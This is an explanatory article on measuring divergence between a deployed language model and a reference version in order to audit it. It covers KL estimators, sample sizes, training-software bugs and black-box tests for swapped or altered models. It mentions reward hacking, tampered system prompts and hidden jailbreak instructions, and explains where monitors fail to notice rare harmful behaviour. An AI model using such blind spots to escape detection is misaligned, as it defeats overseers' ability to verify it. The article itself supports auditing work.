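# Using divergence from a reference model to monitor and audit deployed AI models

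## What does it mean for a model to diverge from a reference model?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the reply. If two models assign the same probabilities for every text, someone who only uses them can't tell them apart.

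Deployed models rarely stay the same for long. Developers fine-tune them, which means training them further on new data or a new reward. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists other changes to models served over the internet: cheaper low-precision copies, lighter models at peak hours, patches against new jailbreaks, and backdoors inserted by attackers. *LLMbench* (2026) notes that providers routinely update weights, safety filters and routing under the same version label, so the model a regulator tested in spring may differ from the one in use by autumn.

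The reference model is the version that somebody tested and accepted, and the deployed model is the version that users reach. A divergence is a number that measures how different the two models' output distributions are on the same inputs. People monitor divergence in the hope that a jump in this number will signal trouble.

A model can diverge from a reference model through reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measurable reward used in training (the proxy reward) while doing badly at what the designers wanted. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction so that a sentiment classifier would rate the result as positive. When they removed the term that held the model to ordinary English, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily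 easily!"

Tampering is an unauthorised change to the system. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. According to official accounts, rogue employees caused two of them and a bad update caused the third. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it changes the probabilities behind every reply, so "the deployed model" has to mean the whole served system, not just the weights.

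Unsafe fine-tuning can happen by accident. In the same GPT-2 project, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward during an overnight training run. Human labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts. The text stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues, who were asleep during the run, discovered what they called "maximally bad output" when they woke up.

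### KL divergence, with three tokens

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $p$ for the deployed model and $q$ for the reference. For a given prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y} p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where the sum runs over every possible reply $y$. In words: take a reply from the deployed model, ask how many times more probable it is under that model than under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over the deployed model's replies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A single reply can have a negative log-ratio, but the average cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

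Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and only three first tokens are possible.

| First token | Reference | Deployed | Term in KL(deployed ‖ reference) | Term in KL(reference ‖ deployed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.0925 | +0.1079 |
| "It" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.1648 | −0.0549 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.072 nats | 0.053 nats |

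The deployed model is three times as likely to open with "Yes", and that increase accounts for all of the positive contribution to the 0.072. If "Yes" and "No" were swapped in the table, the deployed model would have become more cautious but both totals would be the same, so the divergence doesn't measure whether a change is for the better.

The two totals differ because each direction averages over a different model's outputs. *Regularization*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on training from human feedback, explains that with the new model first, the divergence is large where that model puts probability on things the reference considered unlikely. With the reference first, it is large where the new model has stopped doing things the reference often did. For example, if the reference produces a phrase once in a million replies and the deployed model produces it once in a hundred, the deployed-first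 divergence is 0.082 nats and the reference-first divergence is 0.010. Deployed-first is therefore more sensitive to a new bad habit, while reference-first is more sensitive to the loss of a good one, such as a rare but important refusal. Deployed-first also suits an auditor who has many of the deployed model's replies, since those are the outputs it averages over.

### From tokens to whole texts

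The probability of a reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the log-ratio of a whole reply is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Now hold the text so far fixed and average over the next token: the result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the texts that the deployed model writes gives

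$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, the prompt included. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state this as a theorem and build on it. Nobody can compute the left side exactly for large neural models, because the set of possible texts is infinite, so practitioners estimate it from samples.

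Total divergence therefore depends heavily on the length of the text. If every token of a 100-token reply differed as much as in the cleaning-products example, the whole reply would have a divergence of 7.2 nats, and a typical reply would be over a thousand times more probable under the deployed model than under the reference. One such token alone provides almost no evidence. Published figures can be per token or per text, and the reader has to check which. Amini and colleagues measured a divergence of 6.76 for whole texts when they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model of film reviews to write positive ones, a change that anyone reading the reviews would notice. A per-text total also doesn't show where the difference lies, since 7 nats may be spread over a long answer or concentrated in the single word that decides it.

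### Other distances

Four alternatives recur in the literature on model comparison.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each output. It is the easiest measure to interpret because it equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. If it is 0.01 over whole replies, the probability of any kind of reply, including harmful ones, has risen by at most one percentage point. It depends on how much probability has moved, not on the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

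Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each model from the midpoint between them. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, even if one model produces something the other never would, in which case KL divergence becomes infinite. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities (the distance is the square root of $1-\sum\sqrt{p\,q}$) and runs from 0 to 1. Both measures give rare tokens more weight than total variation does and less than deployed-first KL.

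| Measure | Three-token example | Phrase rising from one in a million to one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| KL, deployed first | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| KL, reference first | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Hellinger | 0.124 | 0.070 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The three-token change is ten times as large as the rare-phrase change when measured by total variation, but slightly smaller when measured by deployed-first KL. Total variation is the better measure for an auditor worried about broad drift, and deployed-first KL is better for one worried about a new and unusual act.

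The remaining option does not use token probabilities. A classifier gives each reply a behaviour score from 0 to 1 for one property, such as toxicity, and the auditor compares the two models' average scores or measures the distance between their score distributions. Harmless rewording hardly affects the scores, but the comparison also misses changes the classifier was not built to score. For example, a model that has started giving wrong drug doses in polite language looks unchanged on toxicity.

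### A changed model or changed questions

All of these quantities depend on the prompts as well as the two models, because researchers report an average over a set of prompts, as Amini and colleagues note. Suppose a deployed model differs from its reference by 0.5 nats on cooking questions and by 6 nats on medical ones, and receives no other questions. If medical questions go from 10% to 30% of traffic, the average rises from 1.05 to 2.15 nats even though neither model has changed.

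Two identical models will show zero divergence on any mixture of questions, provided that both answer the same ones. A cruder monitor compares this month's replies with last month's, so a news event that changes what people ask will look like a change in the model. Using the same prompts each time avoids this problem. Chauvin and colleagues send just the letter "x", so a shift in the answer cannot come from users. But a fixed set measures behaviour on those prompts rather than on the ones users care about.

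### A penalty in training, a reading afterwards

Measuring a model against a frozen copy of an earlier version began as a training technique. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted a melody-writing network to follow rules of music theory without forgetting what it had learned from real tunes. They did not fully trust hand-written rules as a measure of good music, so they kept a fixed copy of the trained network and had the new one maximise its rule-based reward minus its KL divergence from the copy.

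Ziegler and colleagues took the idea over for language models. Their method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to please the reward model. The quantity it maximises is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

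where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training, $\rho$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own replies, the last term is $\beta$ times the deployed-first KL divergence. The reward model has learned from text of the kind the reference writes, and far from such text its scores mean little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the same reason: a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. This is also the best argument for using divergence as a warning sign later on, and experiments do find true reward falling as divergence grows.

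Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ ended at quite different divergences when only the random seed differed. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target. Over continuations of 24 tokens, the targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. These are several times the figure in the three-token example.

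The same divergence formula can serve as a training penalty or as a monitor, but its value means something different in each role. When divergence is penalised, training favours changes that earn the most reward per nat. A low final divergence is then partly a result of the penalty, which makes it weaker evidence that the model behaves well. A monitor measures divergence without influencing training. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a training run with the penalty set to zero, in which the software only logged the KL divergence. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert regards as healthy. According to the same lecture, a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. But if a developer starts discarding versions because their divergence is too high, the monitor becomes a mild penalty.

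The reference model also differs. In training, it is the starting point, which may never have passed a safety test. For an auditor, it is the accepted release, which is often the product of all that training. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still penalize divergence from the reference as of 2026, but that the penalty was dropped from the reinforcement learning of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and that K3's training used no reference model at all. An auditor of such a model cannot assume that anything kept it close to an earlier version.

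### What an auditor can compute

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into white-box (all of its internals), grey-box (some of them, such as log-probabilities) and black-box (only prompts and replies).

| Access to the deployed model | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact divergence between next-token distributions at any point in a text, by any of the measures above; sampled estimates for whole texts |
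| Log-probabilities | The log-ratio of each reply, if the reference can score the same text; a partial comparison where only the top few tokens come back |
| Text only | Behaviour scores, and two-sample tests of whether two piles of replies come from the same distribution |

An auditor who sees only text cannot, in practice, estimate KL divergence over whole replies. The auditor would have to estimate probabilities by counting how often each reply occurs, and long replies almost never occur twice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides concrete evidence about the system itself.

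Log-probabilities are getting harder to obtain. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. Providers have a motive to withhold them because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tracked their availability in the leading closed models up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, so an ordinary customer who wants to check Claude against an earlier version can only compare replies.

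## How is the divergence estimated, and how many samples does it take?

The KL sum has a term for every possible reply, of any length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens alone. Efficient algorithms can compute the exact sum only for very simple language models. Amini and colleagues give the example of deterministic finite-state automata, which move between a fixed number of states as they write. The problem is provably hard even for non-deterministic finite-state automata. For neural networks, an auditor has to estimate the sum from a sample of replies.

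An estimate of the divergence is biased if its average over many repeated audits would differ from the true value. It also varies from one audit to the next, and the standard deviation measures how much. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many replies.

### The plain average

The simplest method is to draw $M$ replies from the deployed model, have both models score each one, and average the log-ratios:

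$$\hat K_{\text{plain}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p(y^{(m)})}{q(y^{(m)})},\qquad y^{(m)}\sim p.$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased, but it can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. In the cleaning-products example, the deployed model opens with "No" 60% of the time, and each "No" contributes −0.154. Only "Yes", which it opens with 15% of the time, makes a positive contribution. An auditor who drew ten first tokens would get a negative estimate 27% of the time. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.436, six times the divergence itself, so it takes about 3,600 draws to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true value.

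### Schulman's correction

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many training libraries follow, reduces the scatter by adding a second quantity. Let $r=q(y)/p(y)$, the reference's probability for a reply divided by the deployed model's. Averaged over the deployed model's replies, $r$ is exactly 1, because $\sum p\cdot q/p=\sum q=1$ (provided the deployed model can produce everything the reference can). So $r-1$ averages zero, and adding it leaves the expected result unchanged:

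$$\hat K_{\text{Schulman}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[-\ln r^{(m)}+\big(r^{(m)}-1\big)\Big].$$

When the log-ratio is high, $r$ is low, so their errors partly cancel. A quantity with a known average that is used to reduce error in this way is called a control variate. Every term is also at least zero, because $\ln r$ never exceeds $r-1$.

| First token | Probability when deployed | Plain term | Schulman's term |
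|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | −0.154 | 0.013 |
| "It" | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.15 | 1.099 | 0.432 |
| Average | | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.436 | 0.151 |

With the correction, about 440 draws give the accuracy that took 3,600 without it. Schulman tested both estimates on two bell curves. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain estimate and 1.42 times for the corrected one. When the true divergence was 0.5, it was 2 times and 1.7 times, so the correction helps most when the models nearly agree. Schulman's post also covers half the squared log-ratio, which is never negative but is biased by 0.2% at the smaller divergence and 25% at the larger. Programmers call the plain, squared and corrected versions k1, k2 and k3.

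The weakness of k3 is that $r$ has no upper limit. Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply once in a hundred samples and the deployed model gives it once in ten million. Then $r$ is 100,000 for that reply, and if it appears once in a 1,000-reply audit, it adds about 100 nats to the estimate. The estimate's variance depends on the sum of $q^2/p$ over all replies, which can be infinite.

### Exact sums along sampled texts

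Amini and colleagues use more of what the models compute. The plain estimate keeps only the probability of the token drawn, whereas theirs uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. It applies the token-by-token formula for KL divergence to the sampled texts, adding up the exact divergence at every position:

$$\hat K_{\text{RB}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\big).$$

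RB stands for Rao-Blackwellized, after the statisticians Rao and Blackwell, whose theorem concerns replacing a random quantity with its conditional average. The estimate is unbiased and can't be negative. Chance affects only which texts the auditor samples. The cleaning-products example has only one position, so the estimate is exactly 0.072 every time.

They tested the estimators on the GPT-2 model they fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 continuations of each prompt. The table gives the average estimate over the prompts, with its standard deviation.

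| Estimator | 1 reply per prompt | 5 replies | 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Squaring the first column gives variances of 0.026 for the plain estimate, 6.5 for Schulman's and 0.012 for the Rao-Blackwellized one, which uses exact sums. Using exact sums therefore reduces the variance about as much as doubling the number of replies would. Scaling up from the 512-prompt average gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for the plain log-ratio of a single reply. Estimating the average to within ±0.1 nats on these prompts would take about 1,300 replies with the plain method and 620 with exact sums.

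Schulman's estimate did far worse than the plain average and came out 0.48 too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing $r$ and to very large values of $r$ on negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the fine-tuned model hardly ever writes. The shortfall means that $r$ averaged about 0.52 over the sampled reviews instead of 1. This may be because about half of the original model's probability lay on reviews that the sampling almost never reached. When Amini and colleagues tuned the weight on $r-1$ instead of fixing it at 1, the bias disappeared, but the result was no better than the plain average.

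Their paper also claims to prove that the Rao-Blackwellized variance never exceeds the plain one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, shows that this does not hold in general. For example, suppose the deployed model answers "Yes, always" or "No", each half of the time, while the reference gives each of those answers 20% of the time and "Yes, sometimes" the other 60%. Both of the deployed model's answers have a log-ratio of ln 2.5, or 0.92, so the plain estimate is exactly right from a single reply. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 1.61 for "Yes, always" and 0.22 for "No", so it averages 0.92 but varies between replies.

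Re and colleagues repair this by mixing the two estimates:

$$\hat K_{\alpha}=\hat K_{\text{plain}}-\alpha\,\big(\hat K_{\text{plain}}-\hat K_{\text{RB}}\big).$$

With the best value of $\alpha$, the mixture never has a higher variance than the plain estimate. In practice, exact sums seem to raise the variance only rarely. They reduced it in every configuration of models tested, across several measures of loss and divergence, and in the best case one reply gave as precise an estimate as 17 replies without exact sums.

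Summing over the whole vocabulary counts differences no reader would notice. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with larger ones of the same family and found that most of the divergence came from tiny disagreements about common tokens such as "the" in places where neither model was likely to use them. Two versions of one model may disagree less in this way, but an auditor should check how much of the total comes from tokens that have almost no chance of appearing at that point in the text.

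An auditor who gets only the top few log-probabilities can estimate the divergence by grouping all other tokens into one category. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this estimate never exceeds the true divergence, but it can be far lower. If an interface returned only the probability of "No" in the cleaning-products example, the estimate would be 0.023 instead of 0.072, because the increase in "Yes" would be hidden in the combined probability of the other tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) removes the bias by adding a sampled term for the missing tokens, but that requires the log-probability of whichever token the model sampled.

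An auditor who sees only text has to estimate probabilities by counting tokens, which is a disadvantage even at a single position. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out that the divergence of a known distribution from one estimated by counting is infinite until every possible token has appeared at least once.

### Errors in training software

Several papers since 2025 report that reinforcement learning libraries misuse these same formulas in their KL penalties. Most of the errors concern the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Adjusting the weights changes both the log-ratio of each reply and how often the model writes that reply, and both changes affect the divergence. If software puts the estimate into its loss function and uses automatic differentiation, the resulting gradient omits the change in frequency.

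Tang and Munos (2025) analyze this case in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. With the plain estimate, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. With Schulman's estimate, the average gradient for a single token is that of the reference-first divergence instead of the deployed-first one the designers specified. Tang and Munos think these mistakes affect the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and the published pseudocode of GRPO, a training algorithm that DeepSeek popularized.

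Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained the models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each arrangement.

| Estimate | Where the software puts it | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| Plain | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| Schulman's | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| Schulman's | Loss (as in GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

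Of the two stable arrangements, putting the plain estimate in the reward gave better models. With a weak penalty, Qwen's scores were 19% higher in relative terms on science questions outside its training and 6% higher on mathematics. Shah and colleagues list the settings that produce this arrangement in three common libraries.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps Schulman's estimate but corrects it because a slightly older copy of the model writes the training texts. It multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to that under the older copy. The paper reports that without this correction, tokens that are likely under the reference but have almost no probability under the current model get unbounded weight, and training becomes unstable. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in a similar correction in TRL, where one option used the average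 ratio of the whole text in place of each token's ratio. No automated check caught the bug; a contributor noticed it while comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses Schulman's estimate in its loss. TRL, veRL and Open-R1 also combine token losses differently by default, so the same recipe gives different numbers in each.

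The logged divergence can also be wrong. According to Amini and colleagues, the usual formula in open libraries for PPO, an older training algorithm, gives a slightly low value on average because it leaves out the divergence between the current model and the older copy that generated the texts. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a more obvious error in models that don't write strictly from left to right. With the plain estimate in the loss, the logged KL fell sharply below zero while the model drifted freely.

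Gradient errors don't affect an auditor who only measures a finished model. But developers often cite the strength of the KL penalty they trained with as assurance that the model stayed near its reference. Because of gradient errors, this is poor evidence unless somebody measured the divergence after training and stated which estimator they used.

### Choices that change the number

**Who writes the texts.** All three estimators need replies from the deployed model. According to PyTorch's manual page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result no longer estimates either KL divergence if the tokens come from any other source. In theory, an auditor could reuse old replies from the reference by multiplying each term by $p(y)/q(y)$ (importance sampling). Zhan and colleagues tried the equivalent with two sizes of the model Gemma 3. On one set of open-ended questions, the estimate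 was 295 nats when the right model wrote the texts and about 100 billion when the other one did. On a set of common-sense questions, it fell from 96 to 0.05. Schulman's version barely helped. Successive releases of one model would usually be closer than these two, but the product of the per-token ratios still becomes extreme over hundreds of tokens. Archived reference replies are better used to estimate the reference-first divergence directly.

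*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) describes an approximation that takes less computation when comparing many models. Each model computes log-likelihoods for the same fixed set of prompts and responses, and half the variance of the difference between two models' log-likelihoods approximates their KL divergence. This works only when the models are close to each other and to whatever wrote the responses.

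Drawing more replies to the same prompts doesn't make up for having too few prompts. The model in the earlier example differs by 0.5 nats on cooking questions and 6 on medical ones, and 10% of questions are medical, so the true average is 1.05 nats. The number of medical questions in an audit of 100 random prompts varies by chance, and that alone gives the estimated average a standard deviation of 0.165 nats, however many replies the auditor draws for each prompt. If prompts are easy to get, one reply to each of 1,000 prompts is better than ten replies to each of 100.

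**Sampling settings.** Temperature rescales the probabilities before the software draws a token. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. In the cleaning-products example, the divergence is 0.072 at temperature 1 and 0.083 at 0.5. At 0 it is zero because both models always begin with "No", even though "Yes" is three times as probable in the deployed model before rescaling. Many services also discard unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the most likely ones that together reach 90% of the probability. In the example, this would remove "Yes" from the reference model's options but not the deployed model's, making the deployed-first divergence infinite. Zhan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and discarded nothing, which is the right choice for comparing the models themselves. To compare what users receive,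 the auditor needs to apply the service's real settings to both models.

Interpretability researchers measure how strongly a prompt affects a model by taking the KL divergence between the model with the prompt and without it. An auditor who scores replies under the reference but leaves out the operator's system prompt is partly measuring that prompt's effect. Both models need the same system prompt when the auditor is testing whether the weights have changed, but each should have its own when the test is for changes in the service.

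Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some providers hide it. The probability of the visible answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum. An auditor inside the company can instead measure the divergence of the reasoning and answer together. This total is never smaller than the divergence of the answers alone, so a low total means the answers have diverged little, but a high total may only mean that the model now words its reasoning differently.

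Zhan and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 in the two common units, per token and per text. Per token, the models differed by 0.21 nats on a set of mathematics problems and 0.62 nats on a set of everyday instructions. Per text, they differed by 814 nats on the mathematics and 455 nats on the instructions. The mathematics set showed the larger divergence per text because its answers were longer, by a factor of more than five judging by the ratios of these figures. An audit should therefore report both units along with the average answer length.

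### Rare behaviour

Suppose a harmful kind of reply goes from one in a million to one in a thousand. At a million replies a day, this means about a thousand harmful replies a day instead of one. The deployed-first divergence hardly registers it:

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx 0.0069-0.0010=0.0059\ \text{nats per reply}.$$

Suppose a harmless update makes the model a little warmer in tone, and each token differs by 0.05 nats. Over a 400-token reply this adds up to 20 nats, more than three thousand times as much. Any alarm threshold high enough not to be triggered by the new tone will also fail to catch the harmful replies.

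The simplest way to find such replies is to check replies, by hand or with a classifier, until one turns up. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance that $n$ replies contain none is $0.999^n$.

| Replies in the audit | Chance of seeing no harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

An auditor needs to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. This assumes that the auditor recognises it and that the prompts resemble real traffic. A behaviour that appears only on certain inputs may never come up.

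The same change is much harder to detect in the KL estimate. If nothing else about the model had changed, the auditor would need about 5,500 replies to bring the plain estimate's standard deviation down to half of the 0.0059 nats. Because the variance is roughly twice the divergence, the warmer tone raises the standard deviation of a single reply's log-ratio to about 6.3 nats. The auditor would then need around 4.6 million replies for the same precision, and would also have to know exactly how much of the total divergence was due to tone.

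Full probabilities can make the task much easier. If the harmful reply begins with a distinctive token, comparing the exact next-token probabilities at the first position shows that token's rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without sampling a harmful reply. The auditor has to look at individual tokens, because the rise would still be hard to notice in the total. If the reply starts innocently and turns harmful fifty tokens in, the comparison finds the change only on texts that reach that point.

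Importance sampling, in which the auditor draws from a distribution that produces the harmful reply more often and then reweights the results, can also help. It still takes many samples. Re and colleagues reduced the variance of one such estimator by a median of 12%, an improvement that would have taken about 900,000 more generated texts to achieve by sampling alone.

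## Can an outsider tell that the model being served has changed?

A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model needs to know only whether the divergence is zero, not how large it is. An auditor can test this using only text, by collecting replies from the service and from a reference, measuring the difference between the two sets, and calculating how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The false-positive rate is how often the test reports a change when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is how often the test detects a real change.

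If the developer has published the weights, as Meta has for its Llama models, the auditor can run the declared model and compare its replies with the service's. If the weights are secret, the auditor can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, and will not detect a provider that served the wrong model from the start.

### Comparing two piles of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that needs only text. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the service and the reference. The similarity $k$ of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test compares similarity within each pile with similarity between the piles:

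$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the service and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the reference. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. In the cleaning-products example, where a reply is a single token, two deployed replies agree 44.5% of the time, two reference replies 55.5%, and one of each 49%. The MMD is therefore 0.445 + 0.555 − 0.98 = 0.02. To see whether chance could explain a value, the auditor shuffles the replies between the piles many times and recomputes it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high, the test reports a change.

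For single tokens, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability, which makes it insensitive to changes in rare events. A phrase that goes from one in a million to one in a hundred gives an MMD of 0.0002, a hundredth of the cleaning-products figure, although the two changes have similar deployed-first KL divergences. For longer replies, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers "Yes, safe" or "No, dangerous" equally often, and its replacement answers "Yes, dangerous" or "No, safe" equally often, the MMD is zero because each word is as common in its position as before. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because measures that can separate any two distributions have little power on small samples.

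The test used 25 random passages from Wikipedia in five languages as prompts, with ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. Some of the altered models were quantized, with weights stored in fewer bits to save memory. Others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own output. Median power against these changes was 77.4%. The test detected every replacement by a different model, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75%. It also detected Llama-3 8B more than half of the time after 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, though the prompts were unrelated to code. An auditor therefore has some chance of noticing fine-tuning without guessing its purpose.

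In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is the address at which a provider serves one model). The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints, but would have flagged only one or two by chance. Some diverged more from Meta's weights than a different language model would have.

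Later studies found the test less powerful. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that its power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the power expected of a test that detects nothing.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by using the reference model's weights. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and 100 from the reference model. The reference model then ranks the whole vocabulary at every position of every reply, from the most to the least likely token, and a reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the service's reply scores higher than 93 of the 100 reference replies, its percentile is 0.93. When the service runs the declared model, the percentiles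 from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. When it runs another model, they cluster, and a standard statistical test measures how much.

Each test was limited to 100 requests. The figures below show statistical power averaged over all shares of altered traffic, from 0% to 100%.

| Change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
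| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Neither test can detect the 8-bit version of Gemma. Hidden instructions are much easier to detect, at least when they affect most replies, as these did. Detecting a system prompt that affects replies on only one topic would require test prompts on that topic. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within one pass through the data, whether the examples were harmful or benign.

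The rank test sends each prompt to the service only once and can use prompts from real conversations, so its queries are harder to spot than repeated Wikipedia fragments. A provider that recognised an audit could treat it differently from ordinary traffic.

### Watching one endpoint over time

Log-probabilities make testing much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the top few candidates. They do this ten times in each of two periods, then average each candidate token's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two periods' averages, averaged across tokens. They then shuffle the requests between the periods to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

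They also built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change a test can detect. It contains 58 variants of each of five open models, made by fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights, or pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The fine-tuning runs from 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. The results use AUC, the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

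| Method | Average AUC | Hourly tests for a year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. On the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

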